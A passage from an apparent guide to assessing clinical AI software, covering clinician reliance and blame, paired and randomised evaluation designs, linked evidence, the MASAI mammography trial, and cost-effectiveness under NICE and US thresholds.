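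The opposite argument is that blame affects what happens after the committee has approved the software. Clinicians who expect punishment for its errors may ignore it, and managers may withdraw it after one bad case, as happened to one company's robotaxis after a single accident. If radiologists disregarded the software in 40% of cases, chosen roughly at random, the number of additional cancers found in the example would fall from 15 to nine.

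An assessor can account for this without counting blame as a health outcome. The assessor can include compensation and insurance premiums as costs where there is evidence of their size, and should consider fear of blame when estimating how often staff will use the software. A clinic manager can reasonably weigh the remaining harm to the clinic's reputation, but a public body should report it separately from the effect on patients.

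Blame can also be a reason to use the software differently. Lehner and Yeo simulated several arrangements. In one, the clinician accepts the software's confident findings of cancer, ignores its negative readings and reads the remaining scans herself. Blame almost disappears, because the software is never used to clear a patient, and outcomes still improve. Adding explanations of the software's advice on the remaining scans improves outcomes further, but some explanations lead the clinician to a wrong answer and the blame returns. In another arrangement, with the penalty for a miss halved, she reads every scan first and consults the software only when unsure. Patients and the clinic both gain, though she has more work.

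These rankings depend on the invented scores, which count a false alarm as a minor harm. A man who has an unnecessary prostate biopsy because of a false alarm would not consider it minor. Scoring false alarms as more harmful would lower the score of any arrangement that accepts the software's positive findings without checking them.

### Asking the experts

Lehner and Yeo advise against filling in the matrix by asking clinicians how often they would have been right where the AI was wrong, and wrong where it was right, although this is the cheapest method. Experts tend to overestimate their own accuracy, so they will imagine few cases where the software corrects them. They also tend to believe they would have avoided the errors it led to.

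This second tendency is hindsight bias, which is familiar from malpractice cases. *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, a review of radiologists' mistakes, quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on why a missed finding is hard to defend in court. Once someone has pointed out an abnormality, even lay jurors can see it, and they struggle to excuse a trained radiologist who missed it.

A small amount of this bias could reverse the conclusion of an assessment. In the example, the clinician using AI misses 40 cancers, including 30 she would have missed without it. Suppose a panel of radiologists reviews the 40 scans knowing where each cancer is, and decides that an unaided reader would have caught half of those 30. The panel then blames the AI for 25 missed cancers instead of 10. The AI also helped her find 25, so it appears not to have improved sensitivity.

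### Paired readings

A better method is to record what clinicians decide before they see the AI's output. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 written multiple-choice questions, then saw an LLM's answer with passages from the sources it cited, and could change their own answer. Of the 736 decisions, 498 stayed right and 105 stayed wrong. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones, so accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

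The paired design also let Chanda and colleagues see when physicians gave up a right answer. In 48 decisions the physician was right at first and the LLM was wrong. Physicians gave up the right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a cited passage supported the LLM, and in 2 of the 25 where no passage seemed to support it. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random. Still, the number of errors an AI system causes may depend on how it presents its advice as well as on how often the advice is wrong.

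Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that the paired readings gave every physician a second chance to think about the question, so some might have corrected themselves without the LLM. A control group that reconsidered its answers unaided would show how often this happens.

The design also works only if the clinician decides before seeing the AI's advice. Often the software's marks are on the scan from the start, and a radiologist who has seen them cannot read the scan again as if she had not. Lehner and Yeo suggest having different clinicians read the same cases with and without the software. But radiologists sometimes disagree even without software, so some of the differences found this way will come from the radiologists rather than the AI. The problem does not arise if the hospital plans to combine the clinician's and the software's readings by a fixed rule, because the readings can be made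 separately and a computer can then apply the rule.

### Randomised access

In real services, researchers can choose at random which cases get the AI. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed such a trial at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* The judge chose between releasing an arrested person on a signature and demanding cash bail. In a random selection of hearings, the judge also received a recommendation from an algorithm that scored the risk that the person would miss a court date or commit a new crime.

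The trial's data had a gap that statisticians call the selective labels problem. If the judge demands cash bail, nobody finds out whether the person would have stayed out of trouble after a simple release. The same gap occurs in medicine when a radiologist clears a patient, who then never has a biopsy. The total number of wrong decisions is therefore unknown, with or without the algorithm. But Ben-Michael and colleagues showed that randomisation lets researchers estimate the difference between the two totals.

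Suppose there are 1,000 hearings in each group. Without the algorithm, the judge releases 700 people on a signature, of whom 100 commit a crime and 600 do not. With it, the judge releases 720, of whom 105 commit a crime and 615 do not, so the judge wrongly releases five more people. Nobody knows how many of the 1,000 would commit no crime if released, but the hearings were assigned to the groups at random, so the number should be about the same in both. With the algorithm, the judge releases 15 more of these people and so must wrongly demand cash bail from 15 fewer, which makes ten fewer mistakes overall. This reasoning holds only if the recommendation affects people solely through the judge's decision, so the arrested person must not know whether the judge received one.

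The algorithm made no such difference in the actual trial. The judge's decisions differed from its recommendations in about 30% of hearings when the judge had not seen them and about 25% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendations changed some decisions but did not reduce the share of wrong ones. Following the algorithm in every case would have been worse than leaving the decisions to the judge, largely because it would have required cash bail from more people who did not need it. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

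Randomised access has a limit, because each case goes through only one version of the service. In the cancer example, a large trial would find that clinicians catch 145 of every 200 cancers without the AI and 160 with it. Those totals could equally mean that the AI finds 15 extra cancers and causes no misses, or that it finds 55 and causes 40 misses. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) contains a proof of a similar limit on scoring decisions by what would have happened otherwise. Even when decisions are as good as random, such a score can be estimated from the data only if it is a sum of separate terms, one for each possible outcome. A trial like this cannot estimate Lehner and Yeo's blame penalty, because the penalty depends on the combination of being wrong with the AI and being right without it.

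A hospital could use both methods. It could randomise which scans the software processes, to measure the net effect on decisions, and ask radiologists to save their own reading of a sample of scans before they open the software's. The saved readings would show how many errors the software causes and which cancers radiologists found only because of it. Lehner and Yeo assume a hospital notices such cases only 1% of the time.

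## Linking test accuracy to health outcomes

Most studies of AI readers measure only accuracy. To link accuracy to patients' health, an assessor has to find evidence for the steps in between or estimate them.

### Six levels of evidence

*The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (Fryback and Thornbury, 1991) sorts evidence about scans into six levels, and HTA bodies still use versions of them. The last column of the table applies these levels to software that reads mammograms (X-ray images of the breast).

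| Level | What researchers measure | Example for mammography software |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical quality | Whether the images are good enough | Whether the software can process the clinic's images |
| 2. Accuracy | Sensitivity and specificity | The share of cancers that radiologists flag with the software |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Whether doctors change their view of the diagnosis | Whether a radiologist becomes more suspicious of a shadow |
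| 4. Patient management | Whether tests or treatment change | Whether more women with cancer have early surgery |
| 5. Patient outcomes | Whether health improves | Whether fewer women die of breast cancer |
| 6. Effects on society | Costs and benefits overall | Whether the gain justifies the expense |

Fryback and Thornbury argued that success at each level is necessary for success at the next but does not guarantee it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial that illustrates how an accurate model can do little to improve physicians' diagnostic thinking. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on a test of diagnostic reasoning, but physicians who could consult it scored 76%, compared with 74% for physicians who could not.

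A test can also change treatment without improving health. *Linking the evidence*, by Staub, Dyer and colleagues, cites a study of 71 patients with head and neck cancer in which a PET scan (an image of tissue activity) changed the treatment plan for 32%. That doesn't show that those patients lived longer or better. *Systematic review of the effects of care* cites a finding from a large sample of diagnostic trials that a test's effects on further tests and treatment did not correlate with its effects on patients' health.

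Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks, in *Test-treatment RCTs*, disputed that analysis's assumption that tests change health only by being more accurate. Back pain is a counterexample. Staub, Lord and colleagues (2012), in *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes*, describe a trial in which scans made doctors more confident without changing their treatment plans. Yet in some studies, patients with back pain who had scans did slightly better, apparently because the scans reassured them.

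This objection matters for AI because the prostate software might help only by sorting the queue. An assessor should therefore write down how the software is supposed to improve health before looking for evidence. If the claimed benefit is speed, the assessor needs evidence about waiting times and how shorter waits affect patients, but only has to check that accuracy has not fallen.

### A worked example

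For software that is supposed to find more disease, an assessor can multiply the steps together. The figures below are invented.

Suppose that 80 of 10,000 people screened have cancer. Radiologists now find 74% of the cancers, or 59.2 on average. With the AI they find 80%, or 64, so the AI adds 4.8 detected cancers. Suppose also that a quarter of these extra cancers would never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). That leaves 3.6 people who might benefit. If earlier treatment saves the lives of a tenth of them, the AI averts 0.36 deaths, or one for about every 28,000 people screened.

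The number of extra cancers found is 13 times the number of deaths averted. The other 1.2 people are treated for cancer without benefit, more than three for each death averted. A committee might still accept this, but it could not decide that from the sensitivity figures.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Starting value | Range tried | Deaths averted per 10,000 people |
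|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in sensitivity | 6 percentage points | 3 to 9 points | 0.18 to 0.54 |
| Extra cancers that would never cause harm | 25% | 50% to 10% | 0.24 to 0.43 |
| Remaining people whom earlier treatment saves | 10% | 2% to 20% | 0.07 to 0.72 |

The effect of earlier treatment affects the result most, and it should have the widest range because it has the least evidence behind it. Researchers can measure sensitivity in a reading study or a screening trial, and they can estimate overdiagnosis by following people for years. But the patients in existing treatment trials mostly had cancers that doctors had found by ordinary means, so nobody knows whether treatment helps as much for cancers that only the AI would have found.

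Uncertainty also accumulates along the chain. The AI averts about 0.02 deaths per 10,000 people if all three assumptions are at the unfavourable end of their ranges, and 1.3 if all three are at the favourable end. The calculation also assumes that everyone the radiologist recalls goes for further tests. If only half went, as in Shanghai's eye screening, the benefit would halve.

### Why few trials follow patients to the end

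A single trial could replace the whole calculation. Researchers would randomly assign people to screening with or without the AI, let doctors treat whatever they found, and count the deaths. HTA bodies call this end-to-end evidence. The result would reflect the effects of ignored advice, missed appointments, unnecessary operations and anything else an assessor might forget to model.

The difficulty is its size. Suppose that 16 of the 80 cancers in the example are fatal under current practice. Deaths would then fall from 16 per 10,000 people to 15.64. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is

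n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the death rates in the two groups. The factor 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. With death rates of 0.0016 and 0.001564, the answer is about 19 million people in each group. Even if the AI saved ten times as many lives, the trial would need well over 100,000 people in each group and many years of follow-up.

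Treatment trials are much smaller than screening trials because everyone in them has the disease. In a screening trial, more than 99% of people have no cancer, and the two ways of reading lead to the same result for most of those who do. Researchers therefore measure an outcome that occurs earlier and more often than death, or assessors combine separate studies of test accuracy, changes in treatment and the effects of treatment. HTA bodies call this combination linked evidence.

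### When accuracy is enough

Australia wrote this approach into its guidelines for MSAC in 2005. Merlin, Lehman and colleagues (2013), in *The "linked evidence approach" to assess medical tests*, explain that an assessor can rely on accuracy alone only if the new test finds essentially the same kind of patients who already receive treatment, and there is good evidence that the treatment works for them. They call this the transferability assumption, because the assessor transfers the results of the treatment trials to the people the new test identifies.

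The assumption is easiest to defend when a new test replaces an old one. Staub, Dyer and colleagues give the example of two stool tests for bowel cancer, one for altered DNA and one for blood. If the DNA test is at least as sensitive, and doctors respond to a positive result the same way, accuracy may be enough to recommend it.

An AI reader could meet the same condition by flagging the same cancers as a second radiologist at lower cost. Equal sensitivity does not prove that they flag the same cancers, because each may miss different ones. The assessor has to compare the cancers each one found before assuming that the treatment evidence applies to the AI reader.

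Merlin and colleagues built this reasoning into a procedure for assessors, with a different path for each level of accuracy.

- If the new test is as accurate as the old one, the assessor checks its safety and its effect on patient management, and does not need to review the treatment evidence again. If the new test is less safe, the assessment can stop there.
- If it is less accurate, the assessor stops unless it is safer or has some practical advantage, and otherwise weighs that advantage against the harm from additional mistakes.
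- If it is more accurate, the assessor has to establish what happens to the additional people it identifies correctly.

### Why a better test can need more evidence

Merlin and colleagues conclude that the more accurate test most needs a randomised trial. The extra cases it finds are in people whom the treatment trials did not include, and these people often have a milder form of the disease. Staub, Lord and colleagues, in *Judging when improved test accuracy will lead to improved treatment outcomes*, give the example of CT scans for blood clots in the lung, which detect a milder range of cases than the older type of scan.

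Patients with milder disease have less to gain from treatment. Suppose a cancer treatment prevents a quarter of deaths, however severe the disease. It saves five in every 100 patients who have a 20% risk of dying, but only one in every 100 who have a 4% risk. If it seriously harms three in every 100 patients, it is worth considering for the first group but probably not for the second.

When there is no trial of the test itself, Staub, Lord and colleagues (2012) suggest asking whether the newly found patients run a high enough risk without treatment, and whether treatment reduces that risk by the same proportion as it did in the treatment trials. A similar reduction is more plausible if the treatment worked about equally well for mild and severe disease. The assessor then weighs the benefit against the harm to people treated because of a false positive. If the answers remain in doubt, the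 paper recommends a randomised trial of treatment in only the patients whose benefit is uncertain, which can be far smaller than a trial of screening.

Sánchez describes a 685-patient trial of a current AI product that points out possible growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. Most of the gain came from growths smaller than 10 mm. The researchers did not measure how many patients later developed bowel cancer, so the benefit of removing these additional small growths remains an assumption.

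Merlin and colleagues examined 89 Australian evaluations from 2005 to 2012. Nearly all used some form of linked evidence, and the assessors reported difficulties in 22. The most common problem, found in 9 of those 22, was an unreliable standard for deciding who really had the disease. The prostate assessment has this problem too, since men with low scan scores may never have a biopsy.

The other difficulty is with tests that rule disease out, because standard linking follows the people who test positive to their treatment. If software correctly clears a man whom a radiologist would have sent for a biopsy, he benefits by avoiding the biopsy, or because his doctor finds the real cause of his symptoms sooner. An assessor has to add these benefits separately. The problem is smaller in screening, because most people whom the software clears are healthy.

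### What HTA bodies do in practice

Many assessments of medical tests have not reported health outcomes. Staub, Dyer and colleagues reviewed 149 assessments that 18 agencies in eight countries published between 2005 and early 2010. The assessors reported only accuracy in 71 (48%) and also reported health outcomes in 17 (11%). In the other 61 (41%), they considered intermediate outcomes, most often a change in treatment.

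Assessors who had only accuracy figures still often judged whether the test worked. Of the 71 assessments, 16 concluded that the test was effective and 19 that it was not. Some of these conclusions may be sound, because accuracy can be enough when a test replaces a similar one, but the assessor has to explain why that assumption holds. Staub, Dyer and colleagues found that the assumptions were hard to find in many assessments.

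Evidence on whether a test changes treatment also has weaknesses. In the most common kind of study, doctors write a treatment plan, see the test result and then write a second plan. Staub, Lord and colleagues (2012) warn that doctors may be less careful with the first plan because they know they can revise it. Paired readings with and without AI could have the same weakness, which would exaggerate how much the AI corrects.

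Guidance for assessors is also thin. Ferrante di Ruffano, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Health technology assessment of diagnostic tests*, screened 216 organisations and studied the seven with the most detailed methods for tests: NICE, MSAC, IQWiG, Canada's Drug Agency (under its earlier name) and national bodies in the United States, Sweden and the Netherlands. All seven accept that accuracy alone is insufficient and prefer end-to-end evidence.

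The seven agencies have no common method for the usual case, in which there is no end-to-end evidence. IQWiG relies mainly on direct studies and may commission a new one. NICE links separate pieces of evidence in a formal model. MSAC asks for a written argument that connects the test to the patient's health step by step. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues consider MSAC's guidance the most thorough, and it also covers AI tests specifically. None of the seven explains what to do when a trial and a chain of linked evidence disagree.

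These differences could decide whether the hypothetical AI reader is approved. An agency that insisted on direct evidence would consider its benefit unproven, while one that accepted models could approve it based on an estimated 0.36 deaths averted per 10,000 people, a figure that depends on a survival benefit nobody has measured. The guides were published between 2011 and 2021, and some agencies have since changed their methods, but an assessor outside these agencies still has to choose an approach and justify it.

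### The MASAI trial

AI-supported mammography has unusually good evidence. A randomised trial in Sweden called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) enrolled 105,934 women at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022. It compared AI-supported screening with double reading, the normal practice in European programmes, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the AI arm in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Software called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up about 7% of the total. The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations scored 8 or more, but the radiologists were told to read the images before turning the marks on. The researchers let them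 see the score from the start to make them more alert to high-risk cases and less inclined to recall women with low-risk ones.

The AI therefore served as a triage test that determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, and as an add-on that helped them read it. A radiologist still made every decision, and the radiologists recalled fewer than 40% of the women whose examinations the software put in its highest-risk category (about 1% of examinations).

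Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that appeared before the next round or within two years. These tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. The table combines the results from both papers.

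| Measure | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Recalls for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

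Radiologists using the AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (p = 0.002), with almost the same number of false alarms. The evidence on interval cancers is less clear.

### Why the trial does not prove a 12% reduction

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower in the AI group than in the other group, a ratio of 0.88. But the researchers designed MASAI as a non-inferiority trial, to test whether the new approach was not much worse than the old one. This was a sensible question, because most women in the AI group had one radiologist reading their images instead of two. The researchers decided in advance to tolerate an increase in interval cancers of up to 20%, or a ratio of up to 1.20.

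In MASAI, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancer rates ran from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so the AI approach passed, but the interval includes a 35% reduction, no difference and an 18% increase. If the AI had no effect on interval cancers, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 41% of the time. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute result as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a range of 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

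The approach passed narrowly. The published rates imply 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. With two more cancers among the 53,000 women in the AI group, the upper end of the confidence interval would have been about 1.21, above the limit, and the approach would have failed, although the best estimate would still have favoured the AI.

By the same formula as before, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, 11 times as many as MASAI, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000.

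Some accounts overstate the evidence. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) reported that AI-assisted screening had achieved the 12% reduction, and the radiologist it interviewed treated it as established. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, gives the same figure but notes that it was not statistically significant.

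Non-inferiority may be enough for a screening programme short of radiologists, because the programme gains staff time if outcomes are no worse and readings fall by 44%. It still has to decide whether the 20% margin is acceptable. A 20% increase over the rate under double reading would mean about 350 extra interval cancers per million women screened, and the trial ruled out only increases close to that size or larger.

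### What the extra cancers mean for deaths

The trial calculated sensitivity by dividing the cancers found at screening by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. Sensitivity rose from 73.8% without the AI (262 of 355) to 80.5% with it (338 of 420), and the rise was statistically significant (p = 0.031). However, every additional cancer found at screening raises the percentage, whether or not it would ever have harmed the woman, so the rise is weaker evidence of benefit than its statistical significance may suggest.

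If all 76 of the extra cancers were harmless and the number of interval cancers stayed at 93, sensitivity would be 338 out of 431, or 78.4%. More than two-thirds of the measured improvement could therefore occur without any woman benefiting.

The real situation is probably better than that, but the difference in total diagnoses needs explaining. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet after two years doctors had diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Radiologists using the AI had found 76 more cancers at screening, while interval cancers had fallen by only 11. Chance may account for some of the 65. The rest must be cancers that doctors would otherwise have found at the next screening, later still, or never.

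The European panel considers the extra cancers a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small, invasive (growing into surrounding tissue) and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Hernström and colleagues have stronger evidence of benefit. The AI group had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, and the other group had six. Of the 21 additional cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, a form that has not yet invaded nearby tissue, 12 were high-grade and none were low-grade.

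However, a cancer that would never have caused harm is also likely to be small and confined to the breast. Of the 53 additional invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the least aggressive grade. The AI group also had fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 versus 40), which can be hard to see on a mammogram and more often become interval cancers. This difference could easily be due to chance, but an assessor should look for such differences before assuming that software finds the same cancers as a second radiologist.

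Sánchez points out that none of the three MASAI reports had deaths or overdiagnosis as an outcome, so the effect of AI-supported reading on both is unknown. In the AI group, Gommers and colleagues counted fewer interval cancers that were larger than 2 cm or had spread further (38 compared with 48), and fewer of the types with a worse outlook (43 compared with 59). They presented these counts as descriptions and did not claim that the AI had caused the differences. If the differences are real, they could mean fewer deaths. To estimate how many fewer, an assessor has to take the effect of earlier treatment from other studies, which is the weakest step in the worked example.

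The results may also differ in other services. All the women were in south-western Sweden, and the trial used one AI system and one manufacturer's mammography machines. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of reading screening mammograms, and Swedish radiologists recall few women by international standards. Hernström and colleagues think the radiologists improved with practice, since the gain in detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial. A hospital with less experienced staff, or a country where one radiologist reads each mammogram, may not get the same gain in cancers found or the same reduction in readings.

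Results from the next screening round could help settle the question of overdiagnosis if radiologists read both groups' mammograms in the same way. If the women who had double reading have about 65 more cancers than the AI group in that round, the software was mostly finding cancers early. If the AI group's total remains higher for many years, overdiagnosis is the more likely explanation.

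## Costs, health gains and the price worth paying

To decide whether to buy the software, a hospital needs an estimate of the health gain, but it also needs to know what that gain would cost and how much the same money could help other patients.

### Two ways to set cost against health

The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is the extra cost of a technology over its comparator, divided by the extra QALYs it gives:

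ICER = (cost with the technology − cost with the comparator) ÷ (QALYs with the technology − QALYs with the comparator)

Suppose the prostate software costs a hospital £30,000 more per 1,000 patients than unaided reading, and those patients gain two QALYs between them. The ICER is £15,000 per QALY, which the hospital compares with the health system's threshold.

Net monetary benefit uses the same numbers but includes the threshold in the formula:

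Net monetary benefit = threshold × extra QALYs − extra cost

At a threshold of £25,000, two QALYs are worth £50,000. Subtracting the £30,000 cost leaves £20,000, and a positive result means the software is worth buying. The two measures agree here, but the ICER becomes hard to interpret when a technology saves money or harms health. The table shows four invented results per 1,000 patients.

| Extra cost | Extra QALYs | ICER | Net monetary benefit at £25,000 per QALY |
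|---|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | 2 | £15,000 | £20,000 |
| −£30,000 | 2 | −£15,000 | £80,000 |
| £30,000 | −2 | −£15,000 | −£80,000 |
| −£30,000 | −2 | £15,000 | −£20,000 |

The technology in the second row is both cheaper and better, which economists call dominant. The third row has the same ICER, although its technology is more expensive and worse. In the last row the hospital saves £15,000 for each QALY its patients lose, which is too little if a QALY is worth £25,000. The software in Shanghai's eye screening service was in that position.

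An assessor can also use net monetary benefit to find the highest price worth paying. In the first row, the maker could charge up to £20 more per patient before the net benefit fell to zero. Models that follow patients for life usually discount, giving a cost or a QALY ten years from now less weight than the same amount today.

### The threshold as health lost elsewhere

The NHS has a limited budget, so money for new software comes out of other services, whose patients lose health. NICE (2026) also refers to money that could provide care or treatment elsewhere in the health service. On this view, the threshold should equal the cost of producing one QALY in the services that would lose the money. A new technology that costs less than this per QALY gained adds more health than it displaces.

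In practice the government sets the threshold. In April 2026 it rose from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000, the first rise in 20 years, according to OHE's *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*. NICE said the aims were better outcomes for patients and support for the life sciences industry, and it expected to approve three to five more medicines a year, on top of about 70.

Neither aim is evidence that other NHS services now need more money to produce a QALY. Suppose those services still produce a QALY for every £20,000. A technology that costs £33,000 per QALY, which NICE would normally have rejected before April, gives its patients ten QALYs for £330,000, while patients elsewhere lose 16.5. Nobody can identify the patients who lose out, because the loss is spread over slightly longer waits and posts that stay vacant.

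The patients who gain from a higher threshold are easier to count than those who lose. In November 2026 the trade body for British drug companies estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). An assessor would want to subtract the health lost elsewhere from these patients' gains. That loss would be smaller if the government raised the NHS budget to pay for the new medicines, but the money would then come from taxpayers or other public services.

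### Whether the new range covers devices

The new range applies to technology appraisals, the NICE programme that deals mainly with medicines. In *Medical Treatments*, a written answer to Parliament, health minister Merron (2026) confirmed that it would cover any technology in that programme, including devices. But NICE assesses most devices and AI through its separate HealthTech programme. When asked about that programme a week later, Merron replied that the government had not decided whether to extend the new range to it. NICE had proposed raising the threshold across all its guidance, but was still waiting for an answer when the new range took effect in April. The older range presumably still applies to HealthTech assessments.

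More AI products may soon enter the appraisal programme. NICE's *Accelerating innovation* announced that appraisals would open to digital technologies from April 2026, and that devices would no longer have to save money to be recommended. AI tools for identifying prostate and breast cancer are among the first topics in a new national programme for health technology, according to Clinical Services Journal's *Faster, fairer access to HealthTech under new national programme*.

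An appraisal allows a company selling an AI reader to charge up to £5,000 more per QALY than HealthTech guidance does. A positive appraisal also normally obliges the NHS to provide funding within three months, under the regulations that NICE (2022) describes in its manual. HealthTech guidance carries no such obligation.

### AI added to 3D mammography in the United States

In the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so AI is an add-on. *Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening* (Andersen, Kunst and Richman) models adding Saige-Dx, an AI product, to 3D mammography for women screened every two years from age 40 to 74. In the model, over the lifetimes of 1,000 women, the AI prevented 49 false alarms, 2.1 missed cancers and 0.13 deaths from breast cancer. It added 3.09 QALYs and $936,430 in costs.

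The ICER is about $303,000 per QALY. At $100,000 per QALY, a common American yardstick, the net monetary benefit is

$100,000 × 3.09 − $936,430 = −$627,430

or a loss of about $627 per woman. The AI improves health in this model, but the same money would produce about three times as much health if other care cost $100,000 per QALY.

Andersen and colleagues also ran the model many times with different plausible inputs, and the AI was not cost-effective at $100,000 per QALY in 98% of the runs. Changing its accuracy within the range likely in routine practice did not alter the conclusion. They say the result applies "at current pricing", so a hospital should work out how far the price would have to fall. A woman screened every two years from 40 to 74 has 18 rounds. If every woman attended all of them, the AI would have to cost about $35 less per scan to break even. The price cut would have to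 be larger if some women missed rounds or the model discounted later costs.

### AI in place of the second reader in England

In English breast screening, two readers check each mammogram, so the AI can replace one radiologist. *Cost-Effectiveness and Pricing of AI Technology for Reading Mammograms*, by Wild, Yi and colleagues, models this for women screened every three years between the ages of 50 and 68. The analysis came from the consultancy Adelphi Values PROVE and was presented at a conference in November 2026.

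In the model, two human readers cost £9.66 per scan, with a sensitivity of 86.1% and a specificity of 97.3%. One reader with AI costs £9.55, of which £4.72 is for the AI, with a sensitivity of 89.5% and a specificity of 97.5%. On these assumptions the AI is dominant, because it saves £8.19 per woman and adds 0.0021 QALYs. The table compares the two models, with results per 1,000 women. The English net monetary benefit is calculated from the other figures.

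| | American model | English model |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Assists the radiologist | Replaces the second radiologist |
| Screening rounds per woman | 18 | 7 |
| Extra QALYs | 3.09 | 2.1 |
| Deaths from breast cancer averted | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Extra cost | $936,430 | −£8,190 |
| Threshold used | $100,000 per QALY | £35,000 per QALY |
| Net monetary benefit | −$627,430 | £81,690 |

The English figure of £81,690 per 1,000 women is about £82 per woman, or nearly £12 per scan over seven rounds. The programme could therefore pay about £16 per scan for the AI instead of £4.72 and still break even. That calculation uses a threshold of £35,000, the top of the new range, which may not apply to an AI reader. At £30,000 the highest justified price would be about £15. At £4.72 the AI saves money and improves health, so the decision to buy it does not depend on the threshold.

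### Accounting for the gap

The two models give similar health gains. At $100,000 per QALY, the gain per 1,000 women is worth $210,000 in the English model and $309,000 in the American one. The costs differ by well over $900,000. Since the American health gain is larger, the gap between the models comes entirely from costs, and three things contribute to it.

The first is the comparator. In the English model, each scan saves £4.83 because a second radiologist does not read it, or about £34 per woman over seven rounds. An American hospital that uses one reader cannot make this saving. If the English programme got the same health gain but could not turn the second reader's time into a saving, the AI would cost about £26 more per woman, or £12,200 per QALY. It would no longer be both cheaper and more effective, but its cost per QALY would still be well below either threshold range. The comparator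 therefore cannot by itself explain a result as poor as the American one.

Price makes a bigger difference. In the American model, AI adds an average of $52 per round to costs, even after any savings from fewer false alarms. The English model assumes that an AI reading costs £4.72, or roughly $6. At that price, 18 rounds would cost about $110 per woman, for health worth $309, so AI would be good value in the American model too, even as an add-on. However, an NHS contract may cost more once it includes support and installation.

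The third difference is the number of rounds. An American woman has more than twice as many scans, so any extra cost per scan has more than twice the effect on the total. The extra rounds also add to her health gain, although a scan at 40 finds fewer cancers than one at 60.

Wild and colleagues also show how much the highest price worth paying for the AI depends on what happens to interval cancers. They varied the AI's sensitivity from 80% to 100% and its specificity from 90% to 100% under two opposite assumptions. If every extra cancer found at screening would otherwise have become an interval cancer, there is no overdiagnosis, and the highest price ranged from £1.37 to £129.41 per scan. If the number of interval cancers does not change, every extra cancer found is overdiagnosis, and the highest price ranged from £2.45 to £162.61.

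In the scenario with complete overdiagnosis, the justified price falls as sensitivity rises, because the programme pays to treat more women who gain nothing. The higher maximum in that scenario, £162.61, is therefore probably the price for a system that clears nearly every healthy woman and finds relatively few cancers.

In both scenarios higher specificity justified a higher price, because it spares women further tests and saves the cost of doing them. Higher sensitivity is worth paying for only if it prevents interval cancers, and the MASAI trial left uncertain whether it does. A company that asks for a premium because its software finds more cancers should have to show how the software affects interval cancers, as Wild and colleagues also conclude.

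### Costs that studies leave out

The licence fee is only part of what a hospital pays. The hospital first has to buy the system, connect it to its records and redesign work around it. Hill and colleagues list the continuing work that safe use requires: watching for a fall in performance, auditing outputs, responding to incidents, maintaining cybersecurity, validating updates and retraining staff. Staff also have to check what the software produces. Many products charge by subscription or use, so the bill grows if staff find new tasks for them.

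Leaving out a small cost can change the result when the margin is narrow. In the English mammography model, reading with AI is only 11 pence per scan cheaper than double reading. Suppose a screening unit reads 50,000 scans a year and pays £50,000 for someone to monitor the software. That adds £1 per scan, or £7 per woman over seven rounds, which uses up most of the £8.19 saving. A unit that reads 10,000 scans would pay £5 per scan for the same monitoring, so AI would cost about £27 more per woman than double reading. Hill and colleagues warn that average results can hide poor value at small sites.

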